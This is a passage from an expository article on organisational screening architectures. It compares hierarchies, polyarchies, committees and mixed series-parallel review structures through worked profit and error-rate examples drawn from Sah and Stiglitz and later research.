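A polyarchy instead stops at the first approval, so 1 − p replaces p, and the expected number of reviews is [1 − (1 − p)^n] / p.

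With three reviewers, those in the example's hierarchy read a good project 2.44 times on average and a bad one 1.39 times. Those in the polyarchy read a good project 1.24 times and a bad one 2.19 times. In the balanced pool, the averages are about 1.9 readings per project for the hierarchy and 1.7 for the polyarchy, compared with three for the committee. Reviewers spend most of their effort confirming good projects in the hierarchy and re-reading bad ones in the polyarchy.

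A committee can use the same decision rule as a hierarchy or a polyarchy, or one in between, so these savings don't come from a better rule. If reviews are free, a committee that chooses k well does at least as well as either form of the same size. Each increase in the price of a review costs the committee more than it costs the other two, so at a high enough price the committee does worse than both.

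### The best number of levels

Leave review costs aside for a moment. A hierarchy with n levels earns p_G^n − β p_B^n, measured in units of what the pool's good projects would bring in if the organisation accepted them all. Each level in the example keeps 80 per cent of the good projects that reach it and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The early levels remove many bad projects, but later ones find few left to remove and go on losing a fifth of the good ones. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best number of levels:

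n = ln(β ln p_B / ln p_G) / ln(p_G / p_B)

At β = 1 this is about 1.7 levels. An organisation must have a whole number of levels, so the choice is between one and two, and it earns more with two.

For the bank whose β was 10, the formula gives about 4.1 as the best number of levels. The bank lost 130 on every 200 applications with two loan officers in series, but would make roughly 164 with four such officers. It would refuse 59 per cent of its sound borrowers but lend to fewer than one in a hundred of the unsound ones. This assumes that the third and fourth officers' errors are as independent as those of the first two.

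The corresponding formula for a polyarchy is

n = ln[ln(1 − p_G) / (β ln(1 − p_B))] / ln[(1 − p_B) / (1 − p_G)]

When the pool of projects is better, the best hierarchy has fewer levels and the best polyarchy has more units. An extra level in a hierarchy then catches fewer bad projects and rejects more good ones, while an extra unit in a polyarchy accepts more good projects that the other units rejected. In the example, the best hierarchy has four levels at β = 10, two at β = 1 and one at β = 0.5. The best polyarchy has one unit at β = 1, two at β = 0.5 and three at β = 0.1.

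Costly reviews shrink both. Sah and Stiglitz handle the cost by adjusting β. If each review costs e, the hierarchy's formula still holds once β gives way to

β_H = (1 − α)[z_B − e/(1 − p_B)] / (α[z_G + e/(1 − p_G)])

A higher e makes β_H smaller, so the organisation should act as if its pool were better and use fewer levels. Rejecting a bad project saves less than it seems to because catching it took extra reviews, and rejecting a good one wastes the reviews it has already passed. If e is 5% of a good project's gain, the best number of levels in the example falls from 1.7 to 1.4, and a single reviewer then earns slightly more than two in series. In a polyarchy, β is adjusted in the opposite direction, which also reduces the best number of units.

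### Deciding after each verdict whether to ask again

In a two-of-three committee, the third reviewer cannot change the outcome when the first two agree. If the third reads only the projects on which the first two disagree, the committee makes exactly the same decisions with an average of 2.37 reviews per project instead of 3.

In Koh's (2005) *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the organisation updates the probability that a project is good after each review. It then compares the value of accepting now, the value of rejecting now, and the expected value of one more verdict minus its cost. The best policy has two thresholds, which change as the reviews proceed. The organisation accepts the project once its approvals pass the upper threshold, rejects it if they fall below the lower one, and otherwise asks another reviewer. The decision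 depends on the number of approvals and rejections, not their order. The gap between the thresholds narrows as fewer reviewers remain, and is narrower if reviews cost more. There is usually no formula for the thresholds, but an organisation can compute them by working backwards from the last possible review.

The next table applies this to the running example with at most three reviewers. The two right-hand columns show profit per project after paying 0.03 or 0.06 for each review.

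| Arrangement | Profit before costs | Reviews per project | Net at 0.03 | Net at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.220 | 0.190 |
| Hierarchy of two | 0.275 | 1.55 | 0.229 | 0.182 |
| Hierarchy of three | 0.243 | 1.92 | 0.185 | 0.128 |
| Polyarchy of three | 0.168 | 1.72 | 0.116 | 0.065 |
| Two of three, all vote | 0.340 | 3.00 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Two of three, third reads only split cases | 0.340 | 2.37 | 0.269 | 0.198 |
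| As above, but a first rejection is final | 0.308 | 1.74 | 0.255 | 0.203 |

When each review costs 0.03, the best policy is to ask a second reviewer about every project and a third only if the first two disagree. At 0.06, it is best to drop any project the first reviewer rejects, because its chance of being good is only 22 per cent, too low to justify another review. A project the first reviewer approves has a 73 per cent chance, which leaves enough doubt to justify a second review, and a third if the second is unfavourable. This policy works like a hierarchy for projects the first reviewer rejects and like a majority vote for the rest. Neither a pure hierarchy nor a pure polyarchy of two or more reviewers is the best policy at either cost.

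### The cost of delay

Sequential review is cheaper but slower. A late start reduces a project's value, and a competitor may get there first, as in a patent race. Sah and Stiglitz assume that every accepted project loses some value with each step it waits. A committee then loses the least value to delay, because all its members review at once, and a hierarchy loses the most, because every project it accepts has gone through all n levels. A polyarchy is in between. With three of the example's reviewers, an accepted good project waits for one round of review in the committee, three in the hierarchy and about 1.2 in the polyarchy. Each reviewer added to a polyarchy adds less delay than the one before, because most good projects are approved before they reach the later reviewers.

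A polyarchy also has a limit on its average number of reviews per project. In the example's balanced pool, the average stays below 2.3 however many units the polyarchy has, while each member added to a committee adds another review per project. Sah and Stiglitz therefore think that polyarchies may have an advantage where large organisations are desirable. They add that the ranking on delay could change if committee members have to talk to each other before voting.

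Organisations can avoid part of the trade-off. Koh points out that when a decision requires a minimum number of verdicts, the organisation loses nothing by collecting that many at the same time. When the third reviewer reads only split cases, the first two can read simultaneously, so no project waits more than two rounds. If delay makes each further review more expensive than the last, or if later reviewers are busier and more senior, the organisation should require less evidence to decide as the process goes on.

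### Reviewers of unequal skill

Equal votes make sense for equally able reviewers. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) ask in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* what a group should do if its members differ in ability. Their example is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. Suppose that the head of production judges correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other two 70 per cent. A majority vote is then right 86.8 per cent of the time, so the firm would do better to let the head of production decide alone.

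The best rule gives each reviewer a weight of ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is now the probability that the reviewer is right. By the same odds calculation as before, a verdict from a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies or divides the odds by 9, and one from a reviewer who is right 70 per cent of the time by about 2.3. Taking logarithms turns these factors into weights that can be added. The head of production has a weight of 2.20, and the other two have 0.85 each, too little together to overrule production. If the other two were each right 80 per cent of the time, their combined weight of 2.77 would be enough, and a simple majority would be the best rule.

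Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, also account for the pool and the stakes. An approval counts as plus the reviewer's weight and a rejection as minus it, and the organisation should accept a project if the total exceeds ln β. In the firm with one reviewer at 90 per cent and two at 70, the head of production alone decides when β is 1. When β is 10, the total exceeds the required 2.30 only if all three reviewers approve. When β is 50, even unanimous approval falls just short, so the firm should reject every project without consulting anyone. With other combinations of skill, the best rule may ignore only the weakest reviewers.

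The 1984 theorem assumes that a reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad projects, which the running example's reviewer is not. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, prove a more general result that covers unequal error rates. As Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, restate it, the weight becomes

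w = ln[p_G(1 − p_B) / ((1 − p_G)p_B)]

For the reviewer in the example, the expression in square brackets is 9.3, the same factor that separated the rows of the first table. A stricter reviewer, who approves 70 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones, has the same weight. Strictness affects how many approvals the organisation should require, but not how much each reviewer's vote should count. A reviewer who approves 90 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of bad ones should get almost twice the weight of either.

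Weighted voting requires the organisation to know how good each reviewer is and to say so openly. It also rules out secret ballots, because the count depends on who cast which vote. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that if the organisation insists on equal votes, a weaker member may help the group by strategically voting against their own opinion.

### How seldom the pure forms are best

In *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2001) find that an organisation whose best architecture is a hierarchy or a polyarchy can grow or shrink very little before a different architecture becomes best. They conclude that organisations using either form are usually inefficient.

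In the running example, suppose reviews are free and the organisation chooses the best k for its size. Unanimity is then best for only two or three consecutive sizes, whatever the pool. In the balanced pool it is best for a group of two but not for a group of three. At β = 10 it is best for three or four reviewers. With two, the organisation should reject everything, and with five it should tolerate one dissent. A one-approval rule is best for only one or two sizes. These ranges are short because one dissenting judgement weighs less against the others in a larger group, so a rule that lets one reviewer decide soon discards too much of what the rest have found.

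Koh (2002), in *Optimal Organizational Design in a Dichotomous-Choice Project Selection Model*, similarly finds that when reviews are costly, the pure forms can be best only if the organisation has the minimum number of reviewers that makes reviewing worthwhile, or perhaps one more. This minimum rises when an already poor pool of projects gets worse. Koh cites the small venture-capital firms that closed after the dot-com bubble as a possible example, but grants that other factors contributed.

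In the 2004 paper, however, Koh concludes that if reviewers also choose their approval thresholds and adding members costs money, only the hierarchy and the polyarchy can be best, the hierarchy for poor pools and the polyarchy for good ones. The argument relies on the implausible claim that organisations of different sizes earn the same before costs once they have set their thresholds correctly. A committee of five could keep the thresholds of a committee of three, choose the best k for five votes, and usually earn more, because it has two more independent opinions. Koh finds the best k for a given size and the best size for a given k, but enlarging a committee helps most when k rises too. The case against the pure forms is stronger, at least while reviewers' errors are independent and the organisation can choose how many approvals it needs.

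## Can a mixture of series and parallel review beat both?

Most organisations mix the two forms. A large firm sends proposals up a chain of managers, but committees also report to some of those managers, and several firms may consider the same idea. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation with several chains of reviewers a "polyarchy of hierarchies" if full approval by any one chain is enough to accept a proposal. They compare it loosely to a market economy made up of large firms.

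Suppose there are m chains with n reviewers each. A chain approves a project with probability p^n and rejects it with probability 1 − p^n. All m chains reject it with probability (1 − p^n)^m, so the organisation accepts it with probability

1 − (1 − p^n)^m

In the running example, two chains of two reviewers accept 87.0 per cent of good projects and 17.2 per cent of bad ones. A single reviewer accepts 80 and 30 per cent, so the mixture reduces both kinds of error. A pure hierarchy or polyarchy can't do this, whatever its size.

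The mixture does better because it filters projects and then gives the rejected ones a second chance. Of 100 good and 100 bad projects, the first chain accepts 64 good and 9 bad. The share of bad projects is much lower than if one reviewer had chosen, but 36 good projects are lost. The second chain reviews the projects the first rejected and accepts another 23 good and 8 bad. Sah and Stiglitz describe the polyarchy as replenishing the stock of projects that the hierarchy has thinned out.

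The reverse mixture puts parallel pairs in series. A project must win at least one approval from the first pair and then at least one from the second, so it is accepted with probability [p(2 − p)]². In the example, this arrangement accepts 92.2 per cent of good projects and 26.0 per cent of bad ones, which is again better than one reviewer in both respects.

The two mixtures differ only in which seniors can review a junior's approvals. Suppose the bank has two branches, each with a junior and a senior loan officer. If a junior's approvals go only to the senior in the same branch, the bank has two chains of two. If either senior can review an application that either junior has approved, the bank has a pair of juniors followed by a pair of seniors. The second arrangement is more permissive because it also accepts applications that only the junior in one branch and the senior in the other would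 approve.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that, if costs depend only on the number of managers, an organisation should split a very long hierarchy into shorter chains in parallel and a very large polyarchy into smaller polyarchies in series. A hierarchy of eight of the example's reviewers accepts only 17 per cent of good projects and earns 0.08 per project. Rearranged as two parallel chains of four, the same reviewers accept 65 per cent of good projects and 1.6 per cent of bad ones, and earn 0.32. A polyarchy of eight accepts 94 per cent of bad projects and earns 0.03, but earns 0.21 when split into two polyarchies of four in series.

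### Nesting and the relay theorem

An organisation can repeat this arrangement by treating each group of four, made up of two chains of two, as a single reviewer and arranging four such groups in the same way. This takes 16 people and accepts 94.1 per cent of good projects and 5.8 per cent of bad ones. Another round takes 64 people and accepts 98.7 per cent of good projects and 0.7 per cent of bad ones. With enough rounds, selection can get arbitrarily close to perfect.

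Nesting works here because two chains of two raise any approval probability above about 0.618, the value at which 1 − (1 − p²)² equals p, and lower any probability below it. The example's reviewers approve good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3, which are on either side of that value, so each round pushes the two probabilities further apart. If reviewers approve 60 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones, both probabilities are below 0.618, and repeated nesting in twos would eventually make the organisation reject everything. These reviewers need a different arrangement, such as three chains of two, which would accept 74 per cent of good projects and 12 per cent of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz accordingly claim the improvement only for an appropriate choice of m and n.

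The 2003 working paper *Complexity and Organizational Architecture* argues that an organisation can improve on its members' screening only if its acceptance probability, plotted against the individual's approval probability, forms an S-shaped curve that starts below the diagonal and ends above it. Ioannides (2012), in *Complexity and organizational architecture*, shows that both polyarchies of hierarchies and hierarchies of polyarchies have such a curve. Pure forms do not, since a hierarchy's curve lies entirely below the diagonal and a polyarchy's lies entirely above it.

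Engineers had already worked out how to exploit this with relays, electrical switches that should close when energised and stay open otherwise. A poor relay sometimes does the opposite. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, proved that enough bad relays, properly arranged, make a circuit as reliable as desired. Their method was to replace each relay with a small network of relays, and to repeat this within each network as needed. A relay that closes when it should corresponds to a reviewer who approves a good project, and one that closes when it should not corresponds to a false acceptance. The relay must still respond to its signal at least slightly, just as a reviewer must do better than chance.

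Sah and Stiglitz thought the theorem had little to offer economists. In their view, the circuit becomes perfect because it has an unlimited supply of components, and the wiring is incidental. An ordinary committee with enough members does just as well. Since every reviewer costs money, they regarded an error-free organisation as neither feasible nor desirable.

The example supports them. A plain committee of ten that requires six approvals accepts 96.7 per cent of good projects and 4.7 per cent of bad ones, which beats the 16-person nest on both counts. If reviewing stops as soon as the outcome is certain, however, the nest needs fewer reviews per project, about 5.7 compared with about 7.2 for the committee.

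Wiring matters more for relays because current cannot carry a count of how many switches have closed. Even among circuits, nested pairs are not the best design. In *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?*, Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues calculated the reliability of all 64 ways of building a 64-device network from nested series and parallel pairs. None surpassed "hammock" networks of the same size, which Moore and Shannon had also proposed. A hammock consists of parallel chains with staggered cross-links, so current blocked in one chain can continue in the next. But a few nested networks came very close and used fewer wires.

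### Why mixtures don't beat a count of votes

Sah and Stiglitz nevertheless expected complexity to help when the number of reviewers is fixed. They wrote in 1988 that there should always be some way to divide a committee into two subcommittees, both of which must approve a project, that does at least as well as the undivided committee. This left them with the question of why simple organisations exist at all.

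"No worse" is true by definition, because one of the subcommittees can be empty, but "better" is false if the reviewers are equally able, err independently and all vote. If two of four such reviewers approve a project, its chance of being good is the same whichever two they were, so only the number of approvals is informative. The table sorts 200 projects, half of them good, by that number, with the usual gain or loss of one unit.

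| Approvals out of four | Good projects | Bad projects | Net gain from accepting them all | Share accepted by two chains of two | Share accepted by two pairs in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.0 | 0.8 | 40.2 | all | all |
| 3 | 41.0 | 7.6 | 33.4 | all | all |
| 2 | 15.4 | 26.5 | −11.1 | one third | two thirds |
| 1 | 2.6 | 41.2 | −38.6 | none | none |
| 0 | 0.2 | 24.0 | −23.9 | none | none |

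When exactly two of four reviewers approve a project, there are six possible combinations of approvers. Two parallel chains of two accept the project if both approvers are in the same chain, which happens in two of the six combinations. Two pairs in series accept it if the approvers are in different pairs, which happens in the other four. Both arrangements therefore accept some projects and refuse others on the same evidence of two approvals out of four.

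Splitting a row in this way gains nothing, because its projects either make money on average or they don't. As with three reviewers, each row is worse than the one above, so the best rule is a minimum number of approvals. In the balanced pool the best minimum is three of four, which earns 73.6 units. Two chains of two earn 69.9, and two pairs in series earn 66.2. A two-of-four rule, which accepts the whole middle row, earns 62.5.

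Each mixture's profit is therefore a weighted average of the profits from the two-of-four and three-of-four rules. When β is about 0.58, the middle row breaks even and all four arrangements earn the same. At any other β, one of the two counting rules earns more than both mixtures.

A committee of identical reviewers gains nothing from a more complex arrangement, even when the organisation is uncertain about the pool of projects. If the organisation has to choose a single rule for several possible pools, it can average the gains and losses in each row, and the rule with the highest average profit is again to require a minimum number of approvals. Sah and Stiglitz guessed that simple forms might survive because they cope better with changing conditions, but that explanation isn't needed for such a committee.

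The same reasoning applies to nested committees. Ioannides showed that committees do well when each member is replaced with a replica of the whole committee. Replacing each member of a two-of-three committee with another two-of-three committee cuts false rejections from 10.4 to 3.0 per cent and false acceptances from 21.6 to 12.0 per cent. But the new organisation has nine members, and a simple majority of nine would cut those rates to 2.0 and 9.9 per cent. The nested version can accept a project with four approvals out of nine or reject one with five, depending on which subcommittees the approvals come from.

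### Saving on reviews

The case for mixtures is stronger when each review costs money, because a chain can stop early. Two chains of two can accept a project after two reviews, while a three-of-four committee needs at least three. If reviewing stops as soon as the outcome is certain, the two chains need an average of 2.4 reviews for a good project and 2.5 for a bad one, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 for the committee. The next table gives the profit per project in the balanced pool before review costs and after paying 0.03 or 0.06 per review.

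| Arrangement of four reviewers | Profit before costs | Reviews per project | Net at 0.03 | Net at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 0.201 | 2.18 | 0.135 | 0.070 |
| Polyarchy | 0.119 | 1.89 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Three of four | 0.368 | 3.02 | 0.277 | 0.186 |
| Two chains of two | 0.349 | 2.47 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Two parallel pairs in series | 0.331 | 2.46 | 0.257 | 0.183 |
| First two decide; if they split, the other two must both approve | 0.359 | 2.56 | 0.282 | 0.205 |
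| First must approve, and then either the second or both the others | 0.317 | 1.83 | 0.262 | 0.207 |

Two chains of two reviewers earn more than a rule requiring three approvals out of four once a review costs about 0.033, or a thirtieth of what a good project gains. They are still not the best way to use four reviewers in sequence, because they treat equal evidence unequally, as they do with votes in a committee. If the first reviewer rejects a project and the next two approve it, it goes ahead after three reviews. If the first approves, the second rejects and the third approves, the project needs a fourth review, even though it also has two approvals and one rejection.

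The last two rows show the best policy for each cost, found by working backwards from the fourth review. When a review costs 0.03, the best policy is to accept the decision of the first two reviewers if they agree, and otherwise to require approval from both of the others. When a review costs 0.06, the best policy mixes series and parallel review. A project must pass the first reviewer, and then needs approval from either the second reviewer or both the third and fourth. So a mixture can beat every other arrangement, though the best mixture is not the two-by-two design.

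### Reviewers who differ or cannot pool their votes

If some reviewers are better than others, it matters who approved as well as how many did. In the earlier example, the firm's head of production is right 90 per cent of the time and its heads of marketing and personnel are each right 70 per cent of the time. For any β between about 1.7 and 9, the best rule for this firm requires approval from production and at least one of the other two. This is a hierarchy with a polyarchy as its second level. At β = 5, this rule earns 56 per cent of what perfect judgement would earn. Unanimity and leaving the decision to production alone each earn about 40 per cent, and a simple majority earns 21 per cent.

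However, differences in skill can never make two parallel chains of two the best rule, as long as the reviewers' errors are independent and someone can collect all four votes. The best rule then gives each reviewer a weight and accepts a project if the weights of those who approve add up to more than a threshold. Suppose the chains are A–B and C–D. A and B together are enough to accept a project, and so are C and D, so the four weights must add up to more than twice the threshold. But A and C together are not enough, and neither are B and D, so the four weights must also add up to no more than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out two parallel pairs in series.

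Ioannides also finds that sorting reviewers (putting strong ones with strong ones) works better in hierarchies, while mixing them works better in polyarchies. Suppose a bank has two reviewers who are right 90 per cent of the time and two who are right 70 per cent of the time, and forms two hierarchies that each handle half the applications. Sorting accepts 65 per cent of good applications and mixing accepts 63 per cent, because 0.9² + 0.7² is greater than 2 × 0.9 × 0.7. But sorting also accepts 5 per cent of bad applications, compared with 3 per cent for mixing. At β = 1 these differences cancel exactly, and with a worse pool mixing is better for hierarchies too.

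The strongest reason for a two-by-two design is that nobody can pool the reviewers' votes. Two competing firms, for example, will not vote jointly on each other's investments. If each has two reviewers, it can only decide whether to require one approval or two. The firms together earn 0.349 per project if both require two approvals, 0.216 if only one does, and 0.119 if neither does. The choice matters much less for a single firm with no competitor, which earns 0.275 with two approvals and 0.225 with one. A second firm already gives projects the second chance that a permissive rule would otherwise offer, so requiring two approvals within each firm becomes more valuable.

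### Where to put another reviewer

Organisations rarely design their review process from scratch. They add reviewers and reporting lines piecemeal, and the result is often neither a simple committee nor a neat set of chains. In *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, Christensen and Knudsen (2010) provide a general method for such cases, covering the whole range from pure hierarchy to pure polyarchy. They show, with proof, how to construct the most reliable structure for a given number of people. They also show how reliability changes as people join or leave. Like Ioannides, they draw on Moore and Shannon's work. They intend the method for the complicated hybrids found in banks, purchasing departments and military intelligence, and they demonstrate it on a bank.

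*How Decisions Can Be Organized* (2013), a follow-up article for managers, lists the questions that this approach can answer, including whether adding an employee somewhere in the process would improve performance. In the running example, two chains of two reviewers earn 0.349 per project before costs. Suppose a fifth reviewer joins them.

- Lengthening one of the chains to three raises profit to 0.355.
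- Giving one reviewer in a chain a parallel partner lowers it to 0.344.
- Making the newcomer a final checkpoint for both chains lowers it to 0.322.
- Letting the newcomer approve projects alone lowers it to 0.277.

The newcomer is worth having in only one of the four positions, and the gain there is small. If the organisation could replace its chains with a simple majority vote of all five reviewers, it would earn 0.39.

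Adding a channel of communication can lower profit. If either senior officer in the bank's two branches can take applications from either junior, the two chains of two become two pairs in series, which gives each project more routes to approval. In the balanced pool, this lowers profit from 0.349 to 0.331. It would raise profit only if β were below 0.58, where projects with two approvals out of four are worth accepting.

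The article also compares the harm an inexperienced reviewer does at each stage. In the three-reviewer arrangement that earned 0.308 before costs, the first reviewer must approve and then at least one of the other two must. If one of the second-stage reviewers is a novice who approves half of all projects at random, profit falls to 0.263. If the novice is the first reviewer, it falls to 0.113. A bank with this arrangement should therefore train new staff in the second stage, even if its managers are used to starting juniors on the first reading of every file.

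### What counts as the best design

Reliability, if it means the share of verdicts that are correct, differs from profit as a goal because it counts a false acceptance and a false rejection as equally bad. In the balanced pool with equal stakes, the most reliable design is also the most profitable. Requiring three of four approvals gives the right verdict about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for two chains of two. Reliability is the wrong measure for the bank whose defaulted loans cost ten times what repaid ones earn. If half its applicants are likely to default, three of four is still the most reliable rule for four officers, but it loses a little money. Requiring unanimity is right only 70 per cent of the time, but it earns about a third of what perfect judgement would.

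*An Efficient Frontier in Organization Design* (Csaszar, 2013) compares organisations without choosing a single yardstick. It combines Sah and Stiglitz's approach with signal detection theory, which describes how an observer with noisy evidence decides whether something is present. Csaszar uses the combined model to map a "design space" of organisations and to find which designs dominate others and which trade one advantage for another. The designs that no other design dominates form the efficient frontier, a term borrowed from finance. A design is on the frontier if no alternative reduces one of the two errors without increasing the other.

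With up to four of the example's reviewers available, a single reviewer, a hierarchy of two and a polyarchy of two all fall short of the frontier. Requiring three approvals out of four makes fewer errors of both kinds than the first two designs, and requiring two out of four makes fewer of both kinds than the polyarchy. Neither counting rule beats the mixtures of series and parallel review on both kinds of error. As the designs become more permissive, false rejections fall from 18.1 per cent for three of four to 13.0 for two chains of two, 7.8 for two pairs in series and 2.7 for two of four, while false acceptances rise from 8.4 per cent to 17.2, 26.0 and 34.8. When the two error rates are plotted against each other, the mixtures lie on a straight line between the two counting rules.

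Mixtures can therefore help an organisation that has a limit on one kind of error instead of a price for it. Suppose a regulator forbids the bank to approve more than 20 per cent of unsound borrowers. The two-of-four rule exceeds this limit. The three-of-four rule stays within it but accepts only 81.9 per cent of sound borrowers, while two chains of two stay within it and accept 87.0 per cent. The bank could get the same result by randomly assigning a third of its applications to the two-of-four rule and the rest to the three-of-four rule, but it would have trouble explaining this to rejected applicants.

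Csaszar relates the two errors to an older question in management research about the balance between exploration (trying new possibilities) and exploitation (making the most of familiar ones). He examines how far a single organisation can do both and how its size affects exploration. On the frontier for a fixed number of reviewers, an organisation can miss fewer good ideas only by accepting more bad ones. Adding reviewers can shift the whole frontier, as the comparison with a single reviewer shows, but the frontier does not include the cost of those extra reviewers.

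### The case for a middle course

In a preliminary draft, *The Efficiency of Mediocrity*, Jaspersen and Kretschmer (2019) argue that an intermediate design is often the most profitable. They compare three ways of arranging four reviewers: a hierarchy, a polyarchy and two chains of two. Researchers had tended to assume that the choice between the extremes depends on which of the two errors is worse. A drug regulator, for example, has several stages at which a harmful drug can fail, while a venture-capital firm may let a single partner back a proposal.

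Their argument depends on where each acceptance curve is steepest. If the curve is steep between p_B and p_G, the organisation accepts good projects much more often than bad ones. The polyarchy's curve is steepest when reviewers approve almost nothing, and the hierarchy's when they approve almost everything. The curve for two chains of two is steepest at an approval probability of about 0.58. This design therefore does best in a balanced pool if reviewers approve good projects clearly more than half the time and bad ones clearly less. With the example's reviewers, it earns more than both pure forms for any β between about 0.22 and 2.8.

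With better or worse pools, one of the pure forms is usually best. The mixture can still be best if the reviewers' standards are wrong for the pool. Jaspersen and Kretschmer suggest the case of a large industrial company that starts investing in new ventures without adjusting its corporate culture. Its strict reviewers may suit a polyarchy while its pool suits a hierarchy, or the reverse, and two chains of two are a reasonable compromise.

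Jaspersen and Kretschmer find that the mixture is still the best of the three forms when the pool is roughly balanced, even if each form uses its own ideal approval threshold. That threshold is strictest in the polyarchy and most lenient in the hierarchy. If reviewers can judge projects more accurately, the mixture also remains best in more lopsided pools, so the researchers expect machine learning to favour it.

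The advantage does become much smaller, however, when reviewers can adjust their thresholds. Suppose the reviewers in the example can do this, and their estimates of a project's worth have normally distributed errors. The hierarchy of four does best with a lenient threshold, at which each reviewer approves 95 per cent of good projects and 61 per cent of bad ones, and its profit rises from 0.201 to 0.338. The polyarchy also reaches 0.338, with a strict threshold at which each reviewer approves only 39 per cent of good projects and 5 per cent of bad ones. Two chains of two gain almost nothing from the adjustment and earn 0.350.

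Jaspersen and Kretschmer do not compare these designs with rules that count votes. At every threshold, the profit of two chains of two is a weighted average of the profits from requiring two of four votes and requiring three of four, so the better of those rules earns at least as much. With its own best threshold, the three-of-four rule earns 0.373 before review costs.

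## What changes when reviewers and submitters respond to the arrangement?

A loan officer whose signature is final will probably read a file differently from one whose approvals go to a colleague for review. Fixed error rates assume that the officer behaves the same way in both positions. Sah and Stiglitz drop this assumption in the later part of their paper. Each reviewer sees an estimate equal to the project's true worth plus a random error, and approves the project if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

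(A single threshold makes sense only if a higher estimate is always better news. If estimates of bad projects vary much more than estimates of good ones, a very high estimate can be a warning.)

### Why reviewers in a polyarchy are stricter

With two types of project, let L be the number of times more likely an estimate is to come from a good project than from a bad one. A reviewer who decides alone should approve if L is greater than β. With a second reviewer, the cut-off changes:

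- In a hierarchy, an approval changes the outcome only if the other reviewer also approves, which is more likely for a good project. The cut-off falls to β p_B/p_G.
- In a polyarchy whose reviewers share the profit, an approval changes the outcome only if the other reviewer rejects, which is more likely for a bad project. The cut-off rises to β(1 − p_B)/(1 − p_G).
- In a polyarchy of two competing firms, the cut-off is β(2 − p_B)/(2 − p_G), which is also above β.

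In Sah and Stiglitz's model of the competing firms, half of all projects go to each firm first, and a rejected project moves to the other firm, which cannot tell it from a new one. A firm therefore receives a given project with probability ½ + ½(1 − p), where p is the other firm's chance of approving it. A bad project is more likely than a good one to reach the firm, because the other firm is more likely to reject it. This gives the firm a reason to be stricter than a bureau in a hierarchy, and it has a second reason because nobody rechecks its approvals.

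The next table shows how much this matters in the running example. It assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that reviewers are just accurate enough to approve 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones at their original threshold. The pool is balanced and the stakes are equal.

| Arrangement | Each reviewer approves (good / bad) | Organisation accepts (good / bad) | Profit per project |
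|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, original threshold | 80% / 30% | 64% / 9% | 0.275 |
| Polyarchy, original threshold | 80% / 30% | 96% / 51% | 0.225 |
| Hierarchy, best threshold | 89% / 44% | 78% / 19% | 0.297 |
| Polyarchy, shared profit | 56% / 11% | 81% / 22% | 0.297 |
| Polyarchy, competing firms | 67% / 18% | 89% / 33% | 0.283 |

With fixed error rates, the polyarchy accepts 42 percentage points more of the bad projects than the hierarchy. When the reviewers in each arrangement choose the threshold that maximises their joint profit, the gap is 3 points, and the two arrangements earn the same.

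Competing firms earn less because they are too lenient. Each counts a good project as its own gain even if the other firm would have accepted it anyway. Sah and Stiglitz instead point out that every rejection worsens the mix of projects the other firm sees. The average quality does fall, but the other firm still benefits from the extra projects, because those that pass its test make money on balance.

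Koh extends the result on thresholds to any number of reviewers. As an organisation grows, the best threshold falls in a hierarchy, which offsets its increasing severity, and rises in a polyarchy, which offsets its increasing permissiveness.

A budget can have a similar effect. If an organisation must accept a fixed number of projects, a polyarchy has to set a higher threshold than a hierarchy to reach that number. The better arrangement is then the one that accepts more good projects. If the budget covers 40 per cent of the example's balanced pool, the hierarchy accepts 68.6 per cent of the good projects and the polyarchy 67.9 per cent.

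### The effect of a poor pool

With fixed error rates, a worse pool of projects favours the hierarchy. Sah and Stiglitz find the reverse in a special case where good and bad projects have equal stakes and the errors are uniformly distributed (all errors up to some maximum size are equally likely). A polyarchy then earns more than a hierarchy if fewer than half the projects are good, and less if more than half are.

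Suppose a good project is worth 1, a bad one is worth −1, and errors range from −2 to 2. Estimates of good projects then lie between −1 and 3, and estimates of bad ones between −3 and 1. An estimate above 1 proves that a project is good, and one below −1 proves that it is bad. Any estimate in between is equally likely for either type, so it doesn't help the reviewer distinguish them. Half the estimates for each type of project are conclusive.

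If 40 per cent of the projects are good, firms in a polyarchy should approve only projects they estimate above 1. Each firm then approves half the good projects and no bad ones. Together they accept three quarters of the good ones, for a profit of 0.30 per project. Bureaus in a hierarchy should approve every project they estimate above −1. Together they accept all the good projects and a quarter of the bad ones, for a profit of 0.25 per project. If half the projects are good, both arrangements earn 0.375 per project.

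The arrangements differ only when neither reviewer has a conclusive estimate of a project, in which case the polyarchy refuses it and the hierarchy accepts it. Since the evidence on such projects is worthless, they are as likely to be good as a project picked at random from the pool, and accepting them is worthwhile only if more than half the pool is good.

Sah and Stiglitz use this example to suggest that a polyarchy may be the better institution, since bad ideas usually outnumber good ones. But the reversal depends on each estimate being either conclusive or useless. With normally distributed errors, no estimate is conclusive, and the original pattern returns. If a third of the projects are good and both arrangements use their best thresholds, the example's hierarchy earns 0.154 per project and the polyarchy 0.146, even if the polyarchy's reviewers share the profit. If two thirds are good,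 the hierarchy earns 0.479 and the polyarchy 0.487. Choosing thresholds well makes the choice of arrangement less important, but does not generally change which arrangement is better.

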